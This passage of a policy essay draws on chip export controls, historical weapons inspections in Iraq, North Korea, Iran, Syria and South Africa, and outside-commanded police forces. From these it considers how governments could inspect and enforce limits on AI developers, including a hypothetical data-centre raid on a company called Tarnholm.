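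Chip controls are weakest against someone who only wants to run stolen or published weights, because that takes few chips, far below the November rule's limit. An enforcer could still restrict a model's mass use, because serving millions of users takes large data centres. The November rule also abolished a control on exporting model weights, which was part of a Biden-era regulation the government had never enforced.

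### An enforcer that also wants to sell

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the sales. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, although the units differ slightly. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing was reportedly reluctant to let companies buy the chips.

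Huang argues that a complete ban would speed up the development of competing Chinese chips, while sales keep American technology in the lead. The argument has some force, since a supplier can only cut off a customer who still depends on it. But once a chip without an expiring licence has shipped, the supplier can no longer threaten to withhold it. A government that earns money from each sale also has a reason to keep approving sales.

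Nvidia, the regulated company, also helped to shape the rules. Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about proposed licence conditions for the H200, though it is unclear whether their suggestions had any effect. Companies commonly consult their customers about regulation, but these customers were among the companies that the rules were meant to restrain.

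Congress may take some of these decisions away from Commerce. One senator proposed a 30-day deadline for deciding whether to blacklist Megaspeed. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which its supporters hope to attach to the annual defence bill, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The ban would make it harder for a president to trade the controls away, and would also prevent a president from offering China those chips in return for accepting inspections.

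## What happened when weapons inspectors met governments that resisted?

Governments have accepted inspectors in return for something they wanted, such as an end to sanctions, and then limited what the inspectors could see. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria all did this. South Africa, by contrast, scrapped its nuclear bombs voluntarily and then opened its records. No state has admitted international inspectors to an AI project, so these cases are the best evidence of how a state might resist them.

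### Iraq hides its weapons, then destroys them in secret

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it owned, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, a chronology of the inspections. The council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle everything except nuclear weapons, which it left to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice and to copy or remove any document. Sanctions would remain until Iraq complied.

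Iraq called the plan for long-term monitoring unlawful and refused it for two years. In September 1991, IAEA inspectors found papers about a nuclear weapons programme and would not hand them back, so Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The officials let the team go only after the Security Council threatened force, according to PBS.

Iraq later admitted that in 1991 it had decided to leave weapons out of its declarations. It also secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons that it was supposed to destroy in front of inspectors. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which contains the commission's final accounts, shows how much trouble this caused. Iraq had made 1,550 R-400 bombs and said it had destroyed more than 1,000 of them itself. The wreckage was in too poor a state for inspectors to account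 for about 500. They asked what had happened to the bombs' parachute tails, because the number of tails would set an upper limit on the number of bombs.

For four years UNSCOM often took Iraq's declarations at face value and reported progress. In July 1995 its investigators gathered enough evidence to make Iraq admit to a biological weapons programme. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and handed over many documents from a chicken farm. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it and revised its earlier favourable findings.

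The British Iraq Inquiry records that Kamel also told inspectors Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. He was largely right. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and apparently its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. But inspectors in 1995 had good reason to doubt his claim, because the documents had just shown how well Iraq could lie.

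Iraq gained little by being more open. According to the survey group's report, as summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004), Iraq learned to associate cooperation with "increased scrutiny, prolonged sanctions, and the threat of war". *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how further admissions and further denials both made it unlikely that sanctions would end. In terms of the inspection game, Iraq expected to be penalised whether or not it complied.

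The sanctions were much better at keeping Iraq disarmed than at making it tell the truth. Charles Duelfer, who led the survey group, testified that they restricted Iraq's imports and gave Saddam a reason not to rebuild his weapons, since he still hoped to escape the sanctions.

### Who did UNSCOM's inspectors work for?

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and continued to pay their salaries, which kept the commission's budget to around $35m a year. This arrangement also meant that the inspectors, though independent of Iraq, were still under their own governments' command.

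In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM as cover for spying (Gellman 1999). The commission had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in 1996 it began sending their pictures to Baghdad by radio. According to Gellman's anonymous sources, the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons, and didn't tell UNSCOM's leaders. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM in 1996, found the story hard to believe because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart. But the US government had already confirmed a different operation, which UNSCOM knew about, to eavesdrop for signs of concealment.

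Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and the reports made that complaint much harder to dismiss as propaganda. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM, put its inspectors on the UN payroll.

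Even neutral inspectors need help from national intelligence agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iraq at first claimed to have no nuclear weapons capability, and evidence from these agencies led the IAEA to the programme. Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, therefore accepted intelligence from governments but wanted inspectors to share none in return. This is probably the best available compromise, though governments can still give inspectors false or selective tips.

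### From the 1998 withdrawal to the invasion

By 1998 the Security Council was divided, with France, Russia and China tired of the confrontations, the suffering of Iraqi civilians under sanctions and the loss of trade. In August Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most important information and the council had required Iraq to disclose it. Iraq stopped cooperating in the autumn. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes, and inspectors from UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, did not enter the country until almost four years later.

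In November 2002, Iraq let inspectors return under the threat of an American invasion. A new resolution gave them access to any site and the right to interview anyone without Iraqi officials present. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA another 237 at 148, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). The inspectors made Iraq destroy 72 al-Samoud 2 missiles for exceeding the 150-kilometre range limit. Iraq had declared a range of 149 kilometres for an earlier version.

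The inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They couldn't certify that Iraq was disarmed, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991. They had also held only 14 of the 54 private interviews with scientists that they had requested. France and Russia wanted the inspections to continue. The United States invaded on 19 March 2003, and its own search later confirmed that the stockpiles did not exist.

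The inspectors had come closer to the truth about Iraq's weapons than the American government, but they could not stop the United States, a member of the Security Council, from acting on its own view. It invaded even though Iraq was cooperating more than it had for years. Other governments could easily have concluded that admitting inspectors wouldn't protect them.

### North Korea: exposed but not stopped

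North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Part of the plutonium turns into americium as it ages, so chemists can estimate when it was separated. The inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American intelligence had also spotted two camouflaged sites that probably held waste from the separation.

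In February 1993 Blix, then head of the IAEA, demanded a *special inspection* of both sites. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. It complained in a document circulated by the United Nations (1995) that Blix had treated unconfirmed inconsistencies as facts before his inspectors had started to recalculate. In March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported a breach, and in May the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, for a resolution that only asked North Korea to reconsider.

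The inspectors had done their job about as well as anyone could hope, but nobody was prepared to force North Korea to comply. A war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, and China did not want severe sanctions. Instead, the United States offered a deal, the *Agreed Framework* of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but North Korea kept them away from the suspected waste sites. Earlier that year, the IAEA reported, North Korea had allowed some previously blocked checks as "a special exception" because of its talks with Washington, so it evidently regarded access as something to trade for concessions.

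The freeze lasted eight years, a real achievement with such a reluctant partner. It collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. That December, North Korea disabled the IAEA's surveillance equipment, according to the agency's *Report by the Director General*. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned under a new deal in 2007 but had to leave again in April 2009. In 2022 the agency said it had not been inside any North Korean site since then, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

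### Iran: close monitoring, then almost none

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, when a bomb needs about 90 percent, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. IAEA inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant every day, and instruments there measured the enrichment level continuously. Cameras monitored the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, it had at most 24 days under the deal to give way or risk renewed sanctions.

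The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits in the nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal anyway in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring, and in 2022 it removed 27 cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, so they knew fairly well how much uranium Iran had, but they lost track of its centrifuges.

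On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that the inspectors have never seen the plant and still can't confirm exactly where it is.

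The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. A second war began on 28 February 2026. By November the inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was withholding access even to undamaged sites. Russia and China had voted against putting the subject on the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

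When the bombing started, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where it is. Satellite images show vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels but not what is inside them. Grossi has seen no sign that Iran is rebuilding the damaged plants, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that failure to verify the stock is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. The strikes damaged large buildings, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium, which can be moved by truck.

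### Syria gives up most of its chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people, by some counts more than 1,400, in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, the main ally of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war, it had shipped the last of the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction by June 2014.

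Few disarmament deals have worked so fast. Assad had a lot to gain, because the deal let him avoid the strikes and stay in power as the man whose cooperation everyone needed. Russia could support it for the same reason.

But the declaration was false. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed Assad's government. Russia had been willing to help remove the weapons, but it then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate because it would not let them go on blaming its ally.

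Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let them into places they had never been able to enter, and says it handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW suspects that the old programme used more than 100 undeclared sites. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

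### South Africa opens its records

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, and technicians took the bombs apart before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk revealed that the bombs had existed only in March 1993. South Africa, like Iraq, had destroyed its weapons with no inspectors present, and it had shredded most of the design documents.

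South Africa had kept the operating records of its enrichment plants. The IAEA's inspectors used them to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the plants could have made, and compared that estimate with the amount the government handed over. They could also visit former weapons sites and question the people who had worked there. Within months of de Klerk's announcement, they reported no sign that anything was missing.

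De Klerk's government no longer saw much military use for the bombs, because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. It also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Inspectors had a far easier task because the state wanted them to succeed, so the case offers little guidance on dealing with a state that doesn't.

| Case | Access | Great powers | Consequences of refusal | Reward for complying | Result |
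|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Anywhere, without notice, on paper | United, then split | Sanctions, air strikes | End of sanctions, which Iraq came to think impossible | Most weapons gone, without proof |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Anywhere, and mostly in practice | United on inspection, split over war | Invasion | A hope of avoiding invasion | No stockpiles found; invaded anyway |
| North Korea, 1992–2002 | Declared sites only | China against severe pressure | Weak | Fuel oil and promised reactors | False declaration exposed; plutonium frozen for eight years |
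| Iran, 2015–18 | Daily visits and continuous measurement | United until the US left | Return of sanctions | Sanctions relief | Limits kept |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Only Bushehr since the first strikes | Split | Sanctions and air strikes, already used | No agreed offer | Uranium stock unverified |
| Syria, 2013–14 | Declared sites | US and Russia agreed | Air strikes | No strikes, and Assad stayed | Declared stock removed, other weapons hidden |
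| South Africa, 1991–93 | Sites, records and staff | No dispute | None needed | End of isolation | Nothing found missing |

Strong access rights weren't enough. Iraq faced the most intrusive inspections of all and still deceived the inspectors for four years. Iran from 2015 to 2018 and Syria in 2013 gave up the most in a short time, and in both cases the great powers had agreed on a bargain that rewarded compliance. There are very few cases here, and the countries differed in many other ways. Still, it seems sensible to settle in advance what an inspected state gets for complying, and to make sure that no single government can easily take it away. Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 damaged the monitoring of Iran at least as much as any earlier Iranian deception.

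### Could inspectors do the same with AI?

The comparison works best for large, declared data centres. UNSCOM chose about 50 "check points" in missile production, such as the machines that formed engine parts, instead of trying to watch every step. It put most of these points under cameras. AI inspectors could treat chips as check points in the same way. Compute accounting closely resembles the IAEA's check of South Africa's uranium against the country's records.

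Counting works much worse for model weights than for weapons. A country that hides a bomb has one fewer to show, so inspectors can sometimes spot the gap. Copying a model leaves no such gap, and no component limits the number of copies the way parachute tails limited the number of Iraq's R-400 bombs. A company that deleted a forbidden model would have as much trouble proving it as Iraq had proving it had destroyed its weapons, unless inspectors had secured reliable logs of every transfer since training.

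AI also changes too quickly for this style of inspection. UNSCOM worked in Iraq for more than seven years, but the limit it enforced was stable because a missile that flew 150 kilometres was about as dangerous in 1998 as in 1991. A compute limit weakens as training methods improve, so an AI inspectorate would need the authority to tighten its limits. Companies would probably design models to fall just below each limit, as Iraq did with its 149-kilometre missile.

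Companies own most frontier models, whereas governments controlled all of these weapons programmes. A treaty binds a company only through its own country's law. The Security Council had foreseen a similar problem in Iraq and required the government to pass a law, within 30 days, against banned weapons work by anyone under its jurisdiction, but Iraq still hadn't done so by 1999. A company might also deceive its own government, which could then sincerely promise that no forbidden training is going on. On the other hand, employees of a private company can usually resign and speak to inspectors at much less risk than an Iraqi official like Kamel, who was killed by members of his own clan within days of returning home in 1996.

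The neutrality of AI inspectors would be even harder to protect. An UNSCOM inspector could report where a weapon was but could hardly take it away. An AI inspector with access to the weights might be able to copy the model, and every government with an AI industry would suspect its rivals of sending people to try. Paying inspectors from a common budget would help. Letting the host examine their equipment would too, but it might not reveal everything. Iraqi technicians regularly took UNSCOM's relay stations apart and, if Gellman's sources were right, didn't find the hidden antennas.

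## When can an armed or police force under outside command enforce rules?

UN inspectors formally had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but unlike a police force or an army, they could not force their way past guards who refused to let them in. Police have already searched companies over their AI products, as French investigators did at X's Paris offices. Officers do not seem to have seized a leading developer's data centre to stop a model yet, so the best evidence comes from outside AI.

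### Five choices in designing a force

A parliament that wants a police unit able to enter Tarnholm's data centres has to decide who commands the unit, who pays for it, whose consent it needs before acting, when it may use force, and who hears complaints about it. A bad choice on one of these can undermine the others. If the unit needs Tarnholm's consent to enter, its weapons add very little. If it takes orders from a minister who also buys Tarnholm's models, the minister could hold it back to protect a contract or send it in to win a better price.

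The table shows how four real designs settled these questions. Only three of them ever came into being.

| | UN force under Article 43 | UN and EU police in Kosovo | Federal troops in Little Rock | Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Security Council; command in the field left open | UN officials, later EU officials | US president | Chief constable, under a government-appointed authority |
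| Money | Left to agreements that nobody made | Member states | Federal government | Companies that run the sites |
| Consent | Five permanent members and the states lending troops | Serbia's, after a bombing campaign; later Kosovo's | None from the governor | None for each operation |
| Use of force | When sanctions fail or would be inadequate | Ordinary policing, including arrests | To carry out court orders | To protect nuclear sites and material |
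| Complaints | No procedure | Panels that could only recommend | American courts | Police complaints bodies and courts |

### Why the UN never got its own force

Article 43 of the UN Charter commits member states to make troops available to the Security Council "on its call". The troops would have stayed in their national armies until the Council called for them. Each state was to sign an agreement setting out how many troops it would provide, how ready they would be and roughly where they would be based. No state has ever signed one, according to the United Nations' *Article 43*.

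The one serious attempt to plan a UN force came in 1947. A committee of military chiefs from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on 25 of 41 proposed articles, as Levin (2024) recounts in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, but split over what each member should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted the five contributions to be equal in strength and composition because it feared that unequal ones would favour its Western rivals. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one state could send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. The Soviet Union also wanted the troops to go home within 30 to 90 days of finishing a task, while the others wanted the Council to decide. The Council stopped discussing the plan that July.

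The Cold War doesn't fully explain the failure, because little changed when it ended. Russia supported agreements under Article 43 in the 1990s, but the United States and Britain didn't publicly back them. The United States had also opposed putting allied forces under the committee's command during the 1991 Gulf War. Levin cites another explanation, that states don't want to give up control of their own soldiers. This fits the later history better. Even the Charter left the question of command to be "worked out subsequently". The committee still meets, and did so 33 times in 2023, but it has never helped command a force.

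The UN Security Council authorises willing states to fight under their own commanders, as it did in Korea, Kuwait and Libya, rather than commanding a force itself. A UN force for AI would have the same difficulty with command and more difficulty getting consent, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers and each can veto any use of force by the Council.

Paying for troops has been nearly as hard as commanding them. According to another United Nations account, when the UN sent soldiers to the Middle East and the Congo, several governments denied that the cost was an expense of the organisation. The International Court of Justice decided in 1962 that it was, but France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay their shares. Peacekeeping has recently shrunk again, and figures from Campbell and Cunningham imply that the number of UN peacekeeping personnel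 fell by about half between 2016 and 2025. They blame divisions among the permanent members for the lack of new missions and expect the withdrawal of American funding to strain the existing ones. They add that host governments have become more willing to withdraw their consent.

### Foreign police in Kosovo

In *executive policing*, an outside force makes arrests and enforces the law itself, instead of advising the local police. Kosovo is one of the largest examples. After NATO's bombing campaign drove Serbian forces out in 1999, the UN governed the territory and brought in police from dozens of countries. They patrolled and investigated crimes while training a local force. Recorded murders fell steeply in the first few years, though revenge killings would probably have declined somewhat anyway as time passed after the war.

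In March 2004, the UN police and NATO's soldiers in Kosovo failed to control the most serious unrest they had faced there. Crowds of ethnic Albanians attacked Serbs and other minorities across the territory for two days. Nineteen people died, and rioters burned hundreds of homes and dozens of Orthodox churches and monasteries. The outside forces had full legal powers, but they were too few and too poorly coordinated to stop tens of thousands of people at once.

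An EU mission called EULEX took over much of this work in 2008. It had about 2,000 staff, including police, prosecutors and judges, according to EUbusiness, and could investigate and try serious cases itself. In *European Union Assistance to Kosovo* (2012), the EU's Court of Auditors found that the aid had limited effect, partly because of Kosovo's circumstances and partly because of vague objectives and too few staff. RFE/RL's *European Auditors Slam EULEX Kosovo Mission* reports slow progress against organised crime and corruption, above all in the Serb-majority north.

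The European Commission's *Replies of the Commission to the Special Report* (2012) accepts the findings but points to EULEX's "considerable achievements" in a difficult place. EU officials counted hundreds of investigations and more than 300 verdicts, according to Bruxelles2's *The report of the Court of Auditors on Kosovo* (2012). Critics complained of "near-complete inaction on high-level corruption and organised crime" in an article excerpted in Statewatch's *A damning audit on the EU in Kosovo*. Both sides could be right if most of the verdicts concerned people without much power. The number of verdicts is a poor measure of a force whose main purpose is to reach people the local courts can't.

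EULEX put some powerful people on trial, including Fatmir Limaj, a former guerrilla commander and transport minister accused of war crimes. The main witness against him was found dead in a German park in 2011, apparently by suicide, and judges acquitted Limaj. Foreign police could arrest a minister, but they needed local witnesses who were willing and able to testify. They also needed the government's help every day, which gave them a reason not to antagonise too many ministers. The European Court of Auditors found that Kosovo's authorities gave the rule of law too little priority.

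An outside police force can retake a building without gaining the cooperation of the people needed to run it. In March 2008, Serb protesters occupied the courthouse in northern Mitrovica, Kosovo. UN police stormed it three days later and regained control, but one officer died in the riot that followed. Serb judges and prosecutors joined Kosovo's court system only in 2017, after years of political negotiation.

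### Immunity and complaints

Police who answer to nobody in the place they police can harm people without consequences. The UN gave its staff in Kosovo immunity from the local courts for their official acts. Without immunity, a hostile local prosecutor could stop a mission by arresting its officers. But immunity also protects officers who have committed crimes, unless the UN waives it.

In February 2007, Romanian officers serving with the UN police fired rubber bullets at a demonstration in Pristina and killed two men. An international prosecutor found the shootings unjustified but couldn't establish which officers had fired the fatal shots. Romania withdrew its officers during the investigation, and nobody stood trial. Eight years later, a UN human rights panel concluded that the mission had violated the men's right to life. The panel could recommend compensation but not order it.

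That weakness mattered again in the case of displaced Roma families whom the UN had housed in camps on land contaminated with lead. In 2016 the panel recommended that the UN compensate the people who had complained. The UN instead set up a voluntary trust fund for community projects and paid the individuals nothing.

EULEX had a similar panel, which also lacked binding powers. Ulrike Lunacek, who followed Kosovo for the European Parliament, criticised the mission's "weak internal accountability and weak external oversight" in Greens/EFA's *Kosovo (EULEX)*.

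An AI police force would need protection from lawsuits meant only to obstruct it. But if its officers wrongly shut down a hospital's servers, the victims should be compensated, and the force shouldn't decide whether it was at fault. One solution is to let victims sue the outside body that commands the force, while the officers remain immune. That body would need money set aside for damages, and a court would need the power to order it to pay.

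### Federal troops in Little Rock

In September 1957 Arkansas's governor, Orval Faubus, used state soldiers to stop nine Black students from entering Central High School in Little Rock, though a federal court had approved the plan for them to attend. When a judge ordered Faubus to stop interfering, he withdrew the soldiers, but a crowd of about a thousand then gathered at the school. After a few hours, local police took the students out through a side door.

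President Dwight Eisenhower sent about 1,000 army paratroopers the next day. He also took command of the Arkansas National Guard, the force Faubus had used. Some of the men who had turned the students away in early September were now under orders to protect them. The change required a single signature and no new recruits, which shows that a force's commander can matter more than who serves in it.

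Eisenhower had advantages that the UN police lacked. He had more soldiers than Faubus, plenty of money, and a law that let him act without the governor's consent. It was also easy to check whether the court's demand had been met, by seeing whether the nine students were in the building. An order to switch off Wren would also be easy to check, unlike an order to make it safe.

The troops achieved less inside the school. They escorted the students between classes, but white pupils kicked and insulted them whenever the soldiers were out of sight. The school expelled one of the nine, Minnijean Brown, after she retaliated verbally. The other eight finished the year. Faubus then closed all of the city's public high schools for the next school year, which soldiers could not prevent. The schools reopened in 1959, after a federal court struck down the state law he had used.

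An AI company could respond in the same way. If police make Tarnholm run Wren with certain safeguards, the company can withdraw Wren instead. That is fine for a regulator who only wants a dangerous model off the market, but it is a bad result if hospitals depend on the model.

### Guards who don't supervise

Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary is a police force that protects civil nuclear sites and escorts nuclear material in transit. Its officers, most of whom carry guns, have police powers at the sites, within five kilometres of them and wherever they are escorting material. A chief constable commands the force and answers to a police authority whose members the government appoints. The companies that run the sites pay for the force.

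This looks like a good model for AI. A similar force could guard data centres that hold dangerous model weights, and its officers wouldn't lose their jobs if the company was unhappy with them. A 2023 law already lets the constabulary offer its services outside the nuclear industry with the government's consent, and Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024.

But the constabulary's job is to protect the operator's site from thieves and terrorists. A separate regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, judges whether the operator runs a reactor safely, using its own inspectors and legal powers. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 for failing to protect sensitive nuclear information on its computers between 2019 and 2023. Armed officers guarded the site throughout that period, but they could hardly have noticed the problem, because nobody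 had asked them to inspect the company's computers and few would have known how.

A guard at Tarnholm's gate would notice a stranger carrying out a server, but not an authorised engineer starting a forbidden training run. He could still help an inspectorate by confirming who entered the building and stopping anyone from removing sealed machines. Parliament would have to give him those duties explicitly, since otherwise he would presumably admit anyone the company told him to.

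### Do larger forces work better?

Kosovo and Little Rock are well known partly because they were dramatic, so they aren't a fair sample. Researchers have studied UN peacekeeping more systematically. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), Hultman, Kathman and Shannon compared the number of UN troops, police and observers in African conflicts each month from 1991 to 2008 with the number of civilians killed. More troops and police were associated with fewer killings. Chae's *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* reports that more unarmed observers were associated with more killings. Two proposed reasons are that fighters take observers as a sign that the UN won't act, and that fighters expect stronger forces to follow and hurry to gain ground first.

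In *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon also studied battle deaths in Africa between 1992 and 2011. For each pairing of a government and a rebel group, they report an average of almost 22 deaths a month with no UN troops and about six with 10,000 troops. In a war with five active rebel groups, that would mean about 80 fewer deaths a month. Police and observers made no similar difference to battle deaths, probably because they rarely work at the front.

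The UN doesn't choose its missions at random, however. A government may invite peacekeepers because it already expects the fighting to die down, as The World (2020) points out. Peacekeepers would then get credit for a peace that was coming anyway. The UN may also send more troops after an unusually violent month, when killings would often fall even without them. Voeten (2013) raises this second possibility in *Does Peacekeeping Reduce Violence Against Civilians*, but thinks the original study, by Hultman and her colleagues, largely deals with it. Kocher re-examined the data and found that violence typically fell before peacekeepers arrived. Fighters might have been anticipating them, but Hultman and her colleagues had already accounted for the date the Security Council approved each mission, and their result held.

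*The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek, 2020) handles the problem better. African countries take turns on the Security Council, and a country with more power there can steer peacekeepers towards the places it cares about. The timing of its turn has nothing to do with how a particular war is going, so the study looked only at the changes in peacekeeper numbers that followed from this rotation. This is roughly like assigning some of the troops by lottery. Those extra peacekeepers did protect civilians. The method would overstate their effect if a Council member also used its turn to bring more aid or diplomatic pressure to the same war, but the result makes it much less likely that the whole pattern is spurious.

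The most useful finding for enforcement against an operator may be that peacekeepers reduced killings by rebels more than killings by governments, which Chae reports from Carnegie and Mikulaschek's study. Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson found a similar difference in particular localities. Peacekeepers depend on the host government for access, so they can't easily confront it. The evidence is mixed, since other work comparing UN and regional missions associates larger missions with less government violence too. Still, a force seems likely to be less effective against a target whose permission it needs to move around than against others.

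Missions are also often smaller than the Security Council intends. In South Sudan the Council had authorised up to 12,500 troops, but only about 7,800 were there when Hultman and colleagues wrote. A parliament that gives an AI police unit 50 posts should check how many the unit has filled.

### Seizing a data centre

Suppose a regulator has forbidden Tarnholm to train a successor to Wren. The company ignores the order. An employee then reports that it is on day 60 of a 90-day training run, using 100,000 chips at a site inside the country.

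The regulator first asks a judge for a warrant. The warrant should identify the building, the machines and the activity to stop, and say whether officers may disconnect equipment, copy data and order staff away from their keyboards. It should also protect other customers' servers in the same building. The judge hears the request without Tarnholm present, because a warning would give the company time to move the weights. Tarnholm should get a hearing soon afterwards, perhaps within two days.

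Officers then enter the data centre and Tarnholm's headquarters at the same moment, since staff at headquarters could otherwise send commands to the machines. They bring the regulator's engineers, whose first job is to cut the site's outside connections. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, and 80 seconds over one ten times as fast. It would therefore be safer for the network companies to cut the lines from their end as officers reach the door. The engineers still have to look for undeclared satellite and mobile links.

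The force should usually leave the power on for a while. A computer's working memory may hold the list of running jobs and the keys to encrypted disks, and it is erased when the power goes off. The engineers copy this information, stop the training and shut the machines down in order. If they find a program deleting files, they should cut the power to those machines at once and accept the loss of whatever was in memory. Switching off the building's grid supply wouldn't be enough, because data centres have batteries and diesel generators for power cuts.

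Finally, the officers have to preserve evidence that will survive a challenge in court. The engineers compute a *hash* of each important file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. They give Tarnholm's lawyers a list of the hashes. If the site has 12,500 servers with 30 terabytes of storage each, copying everything at 100 gigabytes a second would take about 43 days. It makes more sense to copy the logs, the code and the weights first, then seal the rest and put it under guard.

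### What the raid leaves undone

The raid stops the machines faster than any fine could, but it doesn't erase the 60 days of work. Developers regularly save the partly trained model in case something breaks, and Tarnholm may have sent yesterday's copy abroad. Finishing the training from that copy would take about 31 more days on 100,000 chips, or 310 days on 10,000 smuggled ones. If the officers had come on day five, finishing on the same 10,000 chips would have taken about 860 days. A regulator that waits for complete certainty can therefore lose most of what a raid could achieve.

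A determined operator can recover quickly after police seize its machines. In February 2024 police from several countries seized 34 servers belonging to LockBit, a gang that encrypted victims' data and demanded ransom. The gang had a new website running within a week. Losing the machines probably hurt it less than what else the police had done, which was to take over its internal systems and expose some of its members. Training an AI model takes far more hardware than LockBit needed, but running a copy of one does not.

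The regulator may also struggle to understand what it has seized. Someone has to get the model running, test it and decide whether it is as dangerous as the regulator feared. British law can punish a person who refuses to hand over a decryption key, but no court can make a hostile engineer explain a complicated system well. The regulator therefore needs its own experts before the raid, and embedded evaluators who already know the company's systems would be especially valuable. It also needs a secure place to keep the weights, because a foreign spy who broke into a police evidence room could copy them.

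The warrant has no force outside the country. If Tarnholm also trains models in a friendly state, police there can raid the second site at the same time if their own law allows it. If that government refuses, only states can take further action.

### Could AI systems do the watching?

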